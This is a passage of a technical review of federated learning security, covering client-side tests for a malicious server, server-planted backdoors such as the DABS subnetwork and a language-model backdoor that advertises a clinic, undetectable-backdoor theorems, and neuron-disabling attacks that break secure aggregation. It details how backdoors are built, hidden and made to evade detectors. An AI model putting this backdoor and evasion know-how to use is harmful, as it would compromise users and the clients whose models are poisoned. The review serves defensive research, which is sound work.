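### A secret fingerprint

The third test leaves the training data alone. The client adds a small multiple of a secret vector $s$ to its update $g$ and sends

$$\tilde{g} = g + \alpha s$$

When the global update $G$ arrives, the client computes the dot product $\langle G, s \rangle$ by multiplying matching entries and summing the products. An ordinary update is nearly uncorrelated with a random secret vector, so the dot product mostly measures how much of the fingerprint remains in $G$.

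The client can calculate the threshold in advance. If $s$ has $k$ non-zero entries of size 1 and the client wants a strength of $S_{\text{target}}$ when nobody else's update counts, it sets $\alpha = S_{\text{target}}/k$. Under honest aggregation, only the client's normal share $f$ of that strength should remain. The client allows a safety margin $\gamma$ and raises an alarm above

$$\tau_{\text{dot}} = \gamma f S_{\text{target}}$$

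With five equal clients, a target strength of 1 and a margin of 3, the threshold is 3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. An honest server should return a strength of about 0.2, and a server that uses only this client's update should return about 1.

El Mestari and colleagues also offer a version based on cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Its threshold is $\min(1, \gamma f)$, or 0.6 in this example. This threshold seems far too high because the formula leaves out the length of the ordinary update. If the fingerprint is a hundredth as long as the update, the cosine is about 0.01 even when the server uses only the victim's update.

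A third rule compares the strength with its average over past rounds. This adapts to changes in who takes part, but if the server attacked from the first round, the average will already be high.

Fingerprinting also requires the server to receive and return the same kind of quantity, either gradients or weights.

### One victim among five clients

The main experiments used small federations with non-IID data. In the first set, the server targeted one of five clients in every round, and El Mestari and colleagues compared the victim's scores with those of honestly treated clients. They report F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are real) and recall $R$ (the true positive rate):

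$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A detector that flags every round as an attack has a recall of 1. If half the rounds are attacks, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.667, so an F1 near 0.667 is very little evidence that a detector can tell attacks from honest rounds.

The table gives F1 at fixed thresholds of 0.01 for flipped labels and 0.9 for the trigger. The percentages are false positive rates, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

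| Dataset | Flipped labels | Trigger | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 (0%) | 0.667 (80%) | 0.800 (50%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 (96%) | 0.906 (16%) | 1.000 (0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.773 (59%) | 0.667 (93%) | 1.000 (0%) |
| PathMNIST | 0.970 (6%) | 0.723 (about 75%) | 1.000 (0%) |
| EuroSAT | 0.864 (32%) | 0.717 (70%) | 1.000 (0%) |

The fingerprint test clearly did best. All three tests caught at least 90% of the attacked rounds, but the label and trigger tests often flagged honest rounds too. The label and fingerprint tests detected the attack in round 1 on every dataset, and the trigger test detected it in round 1 or 2. The label test's early detection on CIFAR-10 means little, because it also flagged 96% of honest rounds there.

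The trigger's false alarms contradict the idea behind the test. On MNIST, the honest global model gave the target label to more than 90% of stamped images in four rounds out of five. Averaging over five clients hardly diluted the trigger. One likely reason is that the clients in these experiments all used the same trigger and target label, so their updates could reinforce each other. The chance-based threshold of 0.25 would have produced at least as many false alarms, so a small federation shouldn't rely on it.

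### Several victims

In the second set of experiments, the server targeted three of seven clients and sent them the average of their three models. The next table gives the best F1 across the tested thresholds, with the one-victim results for comparison.

| Dataset | Flipped labels, one victim | Trigger, one victim | Flipped labels, three victims | Trigger, three victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.720 | 0.667 |
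| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.939 | 0.658 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.983 | 0.737 | 0.659 |
| PathMNIST | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.762 | 0.625 |
| EuroSAT | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.776 | 0.704 |

With three victims, the trigger test did about as well as flagging everything, and its best accuracy was between 52% and 60%. El Mestari and colleagues conclude that it "maintains effectiveness", but these results don't support that. Flipped labels worked well on CIFAR-10 and only modestly on the other datasets.

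Choosing the best threshold after seeing the results also makes both tests look better than they would in practice. For flipped labels, the best threshold was 0.01 on every dataset when there was one victim, but between 0.1 and 0.95 when there were three. A client doesn't know how many other victims there are, so it can't know which threshold to use.

Detection took longer too. The label test still raised its first alarm in round 1 on four datasets but needed ten rounds on PathMNIST. The trigger test took two to six rounds. The fingerprint test needed eight rounds on MNIST and never detected the attack on the other four datasets.

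The fingerprint fails because averaging weakens it. If the server averages the updates of $n$ victims, each victim's fingerprint keeps about $1/n$ of its strength. The fingerprints barely interfere with one another, since independent random vectors with millions of entries are almost perpendicular, but each is still weaker. In an honest round with $N$ clients, a fingerprint keeps about $1/N$ of its strength, so the attack makes it stronger by a factor of

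$$\frac{1/n}{1/N} = \frac{N}{n}$$

The factor is 5 with one victim among five clients, but only 2.3 with three among seven, where the signal's strength rises from 0.14 to 0.33. In the second case, a margin of 3 puts the threshold at 0.43, so the client misses the attack.

A stronger fingerprint is easier to distinguish from the random variation in ordinary updates, but it disturbs training more and leaves the ratio $N/n$ unchanged. If the victims could communicate, they could agree on a shared trigger or class to flip, and their signals would reinforce each other in the malicious average. But if all the clients used the same signal, it would also survive honest averaging better.

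### Twenty and fifty clients

The factor $N/n$ suggests that fingerprinting should work better in a larger federation if the number of victims stays small. El Mestari and colleagues also tested two victims among 20 clients and four among 50, which give factors of 10 and 12.5. The fingerprint generally remained stronger for victims than for other clients if its strength was well tuned, but the separation became more fragile with 50 clients and with an adaptive server optimiser.

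Flipped labels still worked for a single victim at both federation sizes, although the scores of victims and other clients moved closer together as the federation grew. False alarms increased when there were several victims. El Mestari and colleagues left the trigger out of these tests because it usually needs more local training.

Most of these results are plots of scores, without detection rates. The exceptions are tests with 20 clients on MNIST and EuroSAT that varied how unevenly the classes were divided. The MNIST results cover the first ten rounds:

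| Test on MNIST | Very uneven data | Moderately uneven | More even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, one victim | 0.84 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fingerprint, one victim | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Fingerprint, several victims | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The fingerprint's F1 of 0.95 for several victims fits the argument about $N/n$. But it scored about 0.50 for one victim, which the argument implies should be the easiest case, with a factor of 20. El Mestari and colleagues attribute this low score to poor calibration of the threshold. The trigger did worst, with an F1 of 0.20 for several victims on very uneven data.

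The best threshold for the fingerprint was −1 on very uneven MNIST data and in every EuroSAT test. If the score was a cosine, which can't be lower than −1, the client flagged practically every round. Doing that on equal numbers of attacked and honest rounds would give almost exactly the F1 of 0.66 in the table.

### Where the published results disagree

The abstract of *Poison to Detect* gives F1 scores "up to 0.7" for a single victim, which understates how well the fingerprint performed. With a fixed threshold, its F1 scores ranged from 0.667 to 1.000, and it scored 1.000 on four datasets.

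Two sets of results for one victim also conflict. For flipped labels on CIFAR-10, the F1 is 0.676 in one set and 1.000 in the other, although both use a threshold of 0.01. For the trigger on CIFAR-100, the accuracy is 51.7% in one and 98.3% in the other, with a threshold of 0.9 in both. The paper doesn't explain the differences, which might come from separate runs or a different number of rounds. Whether these two tests are useful at all depends on which results are right, so a federation should repeat the experiment before relying on either test.

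The tests on uneven data have a similar problem. El Mestari and colleagues describe the thresholds as fixed in the text, but the caption and the list of thresholds show that they picked the best one for each setting. They also rate flipped labels as the better test for several victims in one appendix and the trigger as better in the other. The scores favour flipped labels.

### Testing for a missing update

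Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, use a trigger to detect the opposite fault, in which the server leaves out a client's update. The client multiplies the trigger's gradient by ten so that it survives averaging. The client accepts the round if the next global model gives the target label to at least 70% of the stamped images. If the update is missing, the rate drops to about 10%, chance level for ten classes.

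One client runs this test in each round, according to a secret rota. The server therefore can't include only the client that is checking. If it drops a fraction $\rho$ of the clients in $k$ rounds, and the checking client is equally likely to be anyone, the chance of detection is

$$P = 1 - (1 - \rho)^k$$

The probability of detection is more than 99.99% if the server drops a tenth of the clients for 100 rounds, but only 2% if it drops one client out of 50 in a single round. These figures assume that the trigger test never misses an omission.

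Each kind of test misses an attack that the other detects. A server that returns the victim's own model preserves the trigger perfectly, so it passes the test of Qin and colleagues. A server that discards the victim's update passes the three tests for targeted overfitting. A fingerprint could in principle detect both attacks. Its expected strength under honest aggregation is about $1/N$, so the client could raise an alarm if the strength is much higher or close to zero. Nobody has published a test of this idea, and in a large federation the honest strength may be too close to zero to distinguish honest aggregation from a discarded update.

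### The cost to the shared model

A client that plants a signal sends a slightly worse update, even if the server is honest. On PathMNIST with 20 clients, El Mestari and colleagues found no visible loss of accuracy when one client ran any of the tests. When ten clients each flipped the labels of 35% of their rarest class, the global model lost about two percentage points of accuracy and didn't recover them. At a flip ratio of 10%, the loss was negligible.

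That pattern fits a simple estimate. If the clients that run the test hold a fraction $f_{\text{det}}$ of the data and there are $K$ classes, the share of wrong labels in the whole federation is at most

$$\frac{f_{\text{det}}\, \alpha_{\text{flip}}}{K}$$

This is because the rarest of $K$ classes can make up at most $1/K$ of a client's data. With half the data, a flip ratio of 0.35 and nine classes, the upper limit is $0.5 \times 0.35 / 9 \approx 1.9\%$. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the model, so the match with the measured loss of two points is partly luck.

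Fingerprints reduced accuracy only temporarily. Triggers reduce it only slightly, but if the honest model keeps responding to them, as it did on MNIST, every participant receives a model with a working backdoor. Qin and colleagues have each organisation train the finished model on clean data, which stops it responding to the triggers. Without such a step, the trigger test can leave a backdoor that anyone who learns the pattern can exploit.

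### False alarms for clients with unusual data

A client whose data is unlike any other client's can mistake an honest server for a malicious one. Suppose only one hospital in a federation has scans of a rare disease, and it flips their labels for the test. No other hospital's update corrects those labels, so the wrong labels survive and the hospital's score looks like that of a client under attack.

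El Mestari and colleagues argue that a client can recognise a real attack by a sudden jump in the score, but they don't report testing this, and it fails if the server attacks from the first round. They also suggest that each client scale its scores by their recent variation, or use a private matching protocol to find clients with similar data and set thresholds together. The matching protocol is more promising for organisations that already know each other, since it would give a client with rare data the honest reference scores it lacks.

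### Honest servers that mistake the signal for an attack

Many servers try to filter out malicious clients, and a client that plants wrong labels or a backdoor does what those filters are meant to detect. *AntiFLipper* (2025), for instance, is designed to detect clients that flip labels. Other filters, such as Krum and the trimmed mean, remove or limit updates that differ too much from the rest.

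In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) measured how easily a server can remove a planted signal by filtering out some clients' updates. They simulated 30 clients fine-tuning small language models, some of them on text with a hidden statistical watermark. With plain averaging, the watermark remained detectable in the finished model. A strong filter kept only 3.5% to 9.9% of the watermarking clients, and the watermark became undetectable. About half of the clients it removed had no watermark.

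In that study, the server used the filter to erase the watermark, but an honest server running it for protection would remove the same updates. The comparison with fingerprints is imperfect because the watermarked text was machine-written and most other clients trained on natural text, which made the watermarking clients easier to distinguish. When all the clients used machine-written text, about 60% of the watermarking clients passed the filter at zero watermark strength, but only 1% did at the usual strength. A client therefore can't get its signal past a filter just by making it stronger.

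If an honest server filters out the client's update, the tests for targeted overfitting report nothing wrong, and the client loses its influence on the model without knowing why. The test of Qin and colleagues raises an alarm, which is correct in that the update is missing, but the server was only following its own security rules. A federation that wants to use planted signals should therefore agree beforehand on which signals clients may add and which filters the server will run.

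## Detecting poisoning and backdoors planted by the server

A client that plants a trigger to test the server knows the pattern and can measure how the model responds to it. But the client doesn't know the trigger for a backdoor planted by the server, and the backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input the client can try.

A malicious client's backdoor has to survive averaging. If ten clients have equal weight and one wants to shift a parameter by 0.5, it has to send a change of 5, because the average keeps only a tenth of it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that a single participant can replace the whole global model, but an honest server has some chance of filtering out an oversized update. A malicious server can add 0.5 to the parameter after averaging, without any client's help, and repeat the edit whenever honest training weakens the backdoor.

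The server's main limitation is its lack of training data, which Raj and colleagues list in their overview of adversaries. Two published attacks get around this in different ways.

### DABS: a subnetwork inside the global model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DABS*, used public images instead of the clients' data. The server first trains a very narrow subnetwork, one neuron wide in each layer. It stamps a trigger, such as a white patch, on copies of the images and trains the subnetwork $\hat f$ to output zero for an ordinary image $x$ and a large value $a$ for its stamped version $\mathcal{T}(x)$:

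$$\min_{\hat w} \sum_x \big[\hat f(\hat w; x)\big]^2 + \lambda \big[\hat f(\hat w; \mathcal{T}(x)) - a\big]^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ balances the two aims. The images need no labels and need not resemble the clients' data. The server then overwrites randomly chosen neurons in each layer of the global model with the subnetwork. The subnetwork contributes almost nothing on a clean image, but its large output on a stamped image pushes the model towards the target class.

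In the experiments, 100 clients trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with ten clients taking part in each round. After the model had converged, the server inserted the subnetwork every ten rounds. The table gives the attack success rate (the share of stamped images that the final model assigns to the target class) and, in brackets, the loss of accuracy on clean images in percentage points.

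| Attack | White patch, IID | White patch, non-IID | Logo, IID | Logo, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client poisons its data | 100% (1.75) | 0.02% (5.98) | 12.3% (1.47) | 13.3% (5.94) |
| One client inserts the subnetwork | 99.9% (0.93) | 84.1% (3.28) | 8.9% (1.24) | 12.6% (3.64) |
| Server inserts it once, at the end | 96.8% (3.29) | 100% (0.28) | 99.6% (7.85) | 99.8% (0.54) |
| Server inserts it every ten rounds | 100% (0.42) | 100% (0.17) | 99.8% (0.26) | 99.9% (0.23) |

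Sun and colleagues conclude that DABS is difficult to detect because it reduces accuracy only slightly (last row), but they tested no defences. A single insertion lowered accuracy by up to 7.85 points, probably because the clients had no chance to adapt to the missing neurons through training. The first of the repeated insertions is the same kind of edit, so it may well cause a similar drop for one round. A client that compares accuracy between rounds would have its best chance of detecting the attack then.

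The attack should also leave a trace in the weights. The subnetwork only works as trained if its neurons get no input from the rest of the model, so the server has to set their other incoming weights to zero or close to it. In a layer with 512 inputs, that can leave a neuron with only one input that affects its output. Scores averaged over a whole layer would hardly change, but a client could check for individual neurons like this. It should check before local training, which would start to move those weights away from zero. Nobody seems to have tried this on DABS, and a deliberately pruned model could raise false alarms.

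### Two models with the same score

Poisoning that makes a model generally worse is much easier to notice. Suppose a client keeps 500 labelled images out of training. An unpoisoned model classifies 460 of them correctly, and a crudely poisoned one only 400. Chance alone typically moves the first score by about six images, so a drop of 60 is clear evidence that something is wrong, though it doesn't show that the server caused it.

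A backdoored model can also get 460 right. If the client could stamp the trigger on all 500 images, the honest model would still get about 460 right, while the backdoored one would assign every image to the target class and get only 50 right. Without the trigger, the two models get the same score. Even the largest drop in accuracy in the last row of the DABS table, 0.42 points, amounts to about two of the 500 images.

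More testing on ordinary data does very little to help detect a backdoor. If the trigger occurs naturally in one input out of 10,000, there is about a 5% chance that it appears among 500 inputs. If it does appear, it would add one error to the 40 the model already makes.

### A language model that advertises

In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that clients were jointly fine-tuning to answer medical, legal and mental-health questions. When a user adds a phrase such as "Can you suggest a clinic?", the backdoored model answers the question and recommends a clinic the attacker chose.

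They first tried to train the backdoor without the clients' data. With question-and-answer pairs invented by another language model, the backdoor worked on 93% of triggered questions, but the average quality of ordinary answers fell from 7.69 to 4.67 out of 10. With a public medical dataset, the backdoor worked on only 32% of triggered questions. With real client data, it worked on 95%, and the average quality of ordinary answers was 7.47.

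The server therefore recovers an approximation of the client data. It extracts likely words from some of the updates and prompts an external language model to write plausible questions and answers containing them, in clean and poisoned versions. After the last round, it fine-tunes the averaged model on both versions and releases the result. The attack added about an hour and a half of computation for one of the medical datasets.

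On LLaMA-3.1-8B with full fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 95% to 100%. On Qwen3-8B it fell to 75% in some settings, so the abstract's "nearly 100%" is an overstatement. Secure aggregation didn't help, because the sum of the updates still reveals which words are common. When GPT-4.1 wrote the examples, the backdoored LLaMA model scored higher than the clean one on ordinary questions in three of four datasets, so quality tests may even favour the attacker. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the external model's writing made the answers more fluent.

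A backdoor can also get into the model before the first round. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) describes a server that trains the starting model on synthetic data from a compromised language model. The server may be a victim itself. The clients then train on clean data and send normal updates, so nothing looks unusual in any round, and a client that compares each model with the previous one will see no sudden change. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2024) found that such a backdoor can persist through training even if the attacker does nothing more.

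### Checks on the client

Most backdoor detectors can't protect clients from a malicious server because the server runs them. *FedSurrogate* (2026) explicitly assumes an uncompromised server, and in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), the server uses a small clean dataset to find malicious clients. *EIFL* (2026) notes that update-filtering schemes generally depend on a reliable server. The table lists the main options remaining for clients.

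| Check | Data needed | Computation | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates by class | Labelled examples and about 20 earlier models | Running the examples through each model | Malicious clients only |
| Size of the last change | The previous model and a record of earlier changes | Subtracting one model from another | A malicious server |
| Trigger search and patching | Labelled examples | An optimisation for many pairs of classes in every round, then fine-tuning at the end | Malicious clients only |
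| Pruning | Clean examples, labelled if retraining follows | Running the examples through the model, often with some retraining | No known test by clients |
| Fine-tuning before use | About 500 labelled examples | About 100 training steps | A malicious server |
| Voting | Labelled examples and about 20 earlier models at each voting client | As for error rates, plus about 200 MB of downloads | Malicious clients only |

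### Error rates by class

A backdoor sometimes lowers accuracy on one class as a side effect. If a model learns to classify cars on a striped background as birds, it may also misclassify some ordinary cars. Suppose a client's test set has 500 images, 50 of them cars, and the number of misclassified cars rises from 3 to 9. Total accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance, but the errors on cars have tripled.

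Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, built a detector on this idea. For each class $y$ and each pair of consecutive models $f$ and $f'$, the client computes two changes:

$$v^s_y = \text{err}(f)^{y \to *} - \text{err}(f')^{y \to *} \qquad v^t_y = \text{err}(f)^{* \to y} - \text{err}(f')^{* \to y}$$

For each class $y$, the client computes two numbers, one for examples of class $y$ that the model assigns to another class and one for examples of other classes that it assigns to $y$. It then checks whether the latest set of numbers is an outlier compared with those from about 20 earlier models. To do this, it uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is relative to its neighbours, and votes against the model if this factor is above a recent average. This threshold is strict, since an honest update can easily be somewhat above average.

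Andreina and colleagues designed the check for a group of clients, but one of their experiments suggests how well a single client might do. In that experiment, only the server checked the model, using 1% of CIFAR-10, about as much data as each of the 100 clients had. It caught every ordinary attack but also rejected 13.6% of honest models. It missed a third of the attacks when the attacker adapted the backdoor to avoid the check. A client with non-IID data could do worse, because it can't measure errors on classes it doesn't have.

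The attackers in these tests were malicious clients, who couldn't predict how a backdoored model would behave on other people's data. A malicious server is better informed, and if it can reconstruct realistic examples from updates, as Zhu and colleagues did, it can use them to reduce the backdoor's side effects before sending out the model.

### Measuring the last change

Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler check against their own attack. The client measures how much the first five and last five layers changed between consecutive global models and compares this with 20 earlier changes. The poisoned update was 2.9 times the average size on one dataset and 2.4 times on the other.

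Zhu and colleagues flag any change outside the range of the earlier ones but give no false positive rate. If honest changes vary randomly around a steady level, the newest of 21 will be the largest about 5% of the time, so a client should require a clear margin before flagging a change. A rule such as "twice the average" would have caught both attacks. However, they note that a server could add a penalty for large changes when it trains the backdoor, or make other updates larger to hide it. They didn't test how much this would weaken the attack.

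This attack happens after the final round, when a client may think training is over and stop checking.

### Searching for the trigger

A client can also try to reconstruct the trigger. Molina-Coronado (2024), in *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, looks for a small pattern $\delta$ that makes the model assign images of class $s$ to class $t$. The search minimises

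$$\mathcal{L}(\delta_{s\to t}) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \omega \lVert \delta_{s\to t} \rVert_1$$

The first term is low when stamped images get the label $t$, the second when clean images keep the label $s$, and the third when the pattern is small. The client repeats the search in every round. At the end of training, it stamps its own images with the patterns it has found and fine-tunes the model on these images with their correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the patterns.

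With $C$ classes, a client has $C(C-1)$ pairs of source and target classes to search, which is 90 pairs for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. Molina-Coronado reduces the work by picking only the most promising target for each source class. To search a pair, the client also needs images of the source class. In the non-IID DABS experiment, each client had at most two classes, so it could have searched at most 18 of the 90 pairs.

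On non-IID MNIST, patching reduced the success rate of two attacks from about 99% to 6.4% and 4.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.4% and 96.4%. On IID Fashion-MNIST, patching reduced the success rate of a third attack, Neurotoxin, to zero, but the improvement was small because the attack had succeeded only 1.6% of the time without any defence.

Malicious clients planted all these backdoors, but the search needs only the global model and the client's own images, so it should work equally well on a similar trigger planted by the server, provided the client also searches the final model. The server never sees which patterns the client has patched. It is less clear whether the search works on other kinds of trigger. A search for a few altered pixels won't find a striped background or a phrase in a medical question, and the tests used small greyscale images and a network with 165,000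 parameters.

The client also can't tell from patching whether anyone planted a backdoor, because models without backdoors also have weaknesses that such a search can find. To check for one, the client could compare the sizes of the patterns. If a pattern must alter 60 pixels for most classes but only 4 for one class, that class is suspicious.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning removes neurons that seem to contribute nothing to the model's normal task. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, lists several pruning methods as defences for a server that has clean data, and a client with clean data could use them too. The DABS subnetwork looks easy to prune because the server trains it to stay near zero on clean images. But to avoid pruning, an attacker could give those neurons some harmless activity or put the backdoor in neurons that the model needs.

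Fine-tuning has the better evidence. Zhu and colleagues let a client train the backdoored model further on its own questions and answers, five at a time:

| Training steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 95% | 87% | 85% | 80% | 42% | 15% | 8% |

A few steps of extra training have very little effect, but 100 steps nearly remove the backdoor. The training uses 500 examples, a fifth of what each client had in the main experiments. Zhu and colleagues report this for one dataset and don't say how the extra training affects the quality of the answers. The training also protects only people who use the client's own copy of the model, so anyone who uses the model through the server still gets the advertisement.

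### Votes that the server counts

In the full version of BaFFLe, the server picks ten clients at random and sends each the new model and the previously accepted models. Each client checks the new model on its own data and votes. If at least $q$ clients vote against it, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

Voting worked much better than a single check. With a history of 20 models and $q = 5$, the clients caught every ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 and rejected only 2% to 3% of honest models. They made no errors on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They missed at most 11% of the adapted attacks. Andreina and colleagues estimate that the vote can tolerate three malicious clients out of ten, even if half of the honest ones judge wrongly.

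This voting scheme assumes an honest server. If eight of the ten voters reject a model, a malicious server can announce that only two did, because no client sees the other votes. It can also send the voters a clean model and everyone else the backdoored one, so that it doesn't have to lie about the count. It can choose voters it controls, or plant the backdoor after the last vote. It can also send voters a history of models that already contain the backdoor, so that the new model looks normal.

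A client can still act on its own result. In BaFFLe's implementation, the clients that train next vote on the model, and those that reject it don't train on it. But the server can corrupt the collective decision, which provided most of the accuracy. *Fantastyc* (2024) describes a system with several servers, in which a client accepts a model only if more servers vote for it than are assumed to be malicious, so at least one honest server must have approved it. Proofs of correct aggregation, which the next section covers, could also expose a server that edits the average. Neither method would help if the starting model already contained the backdoor.

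### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can detect some backdoors. They consider a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

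The first result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are short strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The trainer adds a verifier that runs alongside the model and checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature of the rest. The verifier overrides the model's answer only when the signature is valid.

Someone who can only query the model can't detect this backdoor. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Even someone who can read the weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, because that would amount to forging a signature. They may well notice the signature verifier, however, because the construction doesn't hide it.

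The second result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It protects the backdoor even from someone who sees all the weights and the training data. The main example is a network with one hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$, whereas a dishonest trainer draws vectors whose dot products with a secret vector $k$ are always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the cosines' signs and flips the classification.

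For example, the vectors (0.2, 0.3), (1.1, 0.4) and (−0.9, 0.4) look unremarkable, but their dot products with $k = (1, 1)$ are 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5. An inspector could find $k$ by trial and error in two dimensions, but in many dimensions, distinguishing such vectors from random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) that underlie post-quantum cryptography. The trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, assuming the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

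### What the theorems mean for federated learning

Held-out tests, per-class error rates and votes based on them use only the model's outputs, so the signature result means they can't rule out a backdoor in any kind of classifier, however much data the clients have. Trigger search can't rule one out either, even though it uses the weights.

But a client in federated learning has the weights, so the first result doesn't rule out finding a backdoor by inspecting them. If the members have agreed on the architecture, the server also has to fit the verifier into existing neurons. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some verifiers fit into a shallow network and add little to a large one. They think a trainer could plausibly hide one well, but they haven't proved it.

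The second result doesn't cover the networks normally trained in federated learning, which have many layers, all adjusted over many rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether its backdoors can survive further gradient descent. A client also has more information than the inspector in the theorem, because it receives a series of intermediate models and has its own updates. Their introduction's claim that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore too broad for federated learning, but clients still can't assume that their checks would find every backdoor.

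Fine-tuning also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same answers and has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent can't change it. A server could hardly do this to the whole model during training, since every client would notice that its update was zero. But most natural versions of the signature backdoor are also immune to gradient descent, and a small group of weights that never changes is much harder to notice.

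Some protections work without detecting anything. A client can add random noise to several copies of an input and average the model's answers, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. This needs no training data and only a fixed number of extra queries. However, it reduces accuracy, and a server that knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. Clients can also generate the random starting weights jointly so that the server can't choose them. This would block the kind of tampering used in the second result, but not later edits to the model.

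## Comparing models across clients and verifying the server's work

The checks so far examine the model that one client receives. But a server can also attack a client by tampering with the models it sends to the other clients, and it may leave the victim's own model unaltered.

### How a server empties the secure sum

Secure aggregation reveals the sum of the clients' updates, so if every update except one is zero, it reveals that one update. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a server can arrange this by sending different models to different clients in the same round, which they call model inconsistency.

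The server can force a client's update to zero by disabling the client's neurons. If it sets a ReLU neuron's weights to 0 and its bias to −1, the neuron is inactive for every input, so its gradient is always zero. In a network with normalisation layers, the server only needs to set the scale and shift of those layers to zero. The biases of the last layer still get a gradient because no ReLU follows them. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, these biases are only 1,000 of about 25 million parameters, so the server can ignore them.

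Suppose clients A, B and C train a model with one parameter and have gradients of 4, 1 and 3. To mask these gradients, A and B share the number 7, A and C share 3, and B and C share 5. One client in each pair adds the shared number to its gradient and the other subtracts it.

| | A sends | B sends | C sends | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest round | 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 | 1 − 7 + 5 = −1 | 3 − 3 − 5 = −5 | 8 |
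| B and C receive a disabled model | 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 | 0 − 7 + 5 = −2 | 0 − 3 − 5 = −8 | 4 |

The masks cancel in both rounds, as they should. In the second round, the server learns that A's gradient is 4.

The attack also works with FedAvg. A disabled model doesn't change during local training, so B and C return exactly the parameters they received. The server subtracts two copies of those parameters from the sum and is left with A's trained model. It can then run any reconstruction method on A's update as if secure aggregation weren't there. A larger round gives A no extra protection, because with 5,000 clients the server would subtract 4,999 copies.

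### Changing only two parameters

Disabling a whole model is easy to notice, so Pasquini and colleagues built a second version of the attack that reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular photograph is in A's batch.

The server trains A's model so that one chosen neuron activates only for that photograph. It sends everyone else nearly the same model, but with that neuron disabled. All the clients contribute to the sum as usual, but only A can contribute to the gradient of the chosen neuron's parameters. If that gradient isn't zero, the photograph was probably in A's batch.

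The experiment used a ResNet-20 with layer normalisation. Batch normalisation would have made the attack too easy, because clients also return running averages that reveal whether the neuron was active. The attack used two parameters, about 0.0007% of the total. The server trained the neuron on images from one of three datasets and attacked a client whose images came from another, with 50 target photographs for each combination. The attack never missed a photograph that was present. Its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst case. Most of the errors came from images that looked like the target, so the server learns something about A's data even from a false positive.

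### Why one client may see nothing wrong

When the server disables the other clients' models, A can receive the ordinary global model. Its weights are normal, its losses haven't jumped and no example dominates its gradient, so none of the checks described so far would reveal the attack.

B and C can easily see that their gradients are zero everywhere. But their data isn't at risk, and in standard federated learning they can warn A only through the server.

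Even B and C have little to notice in the two-parameter version, because many gradients in a well-trained network are already zero, and two more zeros don't stand out. The share of zeros also grows as training goes on. The server can make the first version less obvious too, by sending B and C a well-trained model and A a poorly trained one. A's large gradient then dominates the sum, although the result is noisier. A could detect this variant by comparing the new model with its previous one.

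Clients can defend against a disabled model without communicating with each other. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a client with a zero gradient should leave before secure aggregation starts. If B and C leave, only A remains, and the protocol won't reveal a sum with so few participants. This doesn't help against the two-parameter version of the attack, which clients can detect only by comparing their models.

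### Comparing hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. Each client can hash the model it received and send the hash to the other clients, and they all stop if any two hashes differ.

However, these messages normally pass through the server, which could replace B's hash with the one A expects. Clients therefore have to sign their hashes and get each other's public keys from a source they trust. Pasquini and colleagues point out that secure aggregation against a malicious server already depends on such a public-key infrastructure.

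The comparison also adds a round of messages, during which every phone has to stay online. The clients can combine it with the key exchange that sets up secure aggregation, but some systems reuse old keys and skip the exchange in most training rounds. The amount of data is modest, since a phone would download about 480 kilobytes if each of 5,000 clients sent a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature.

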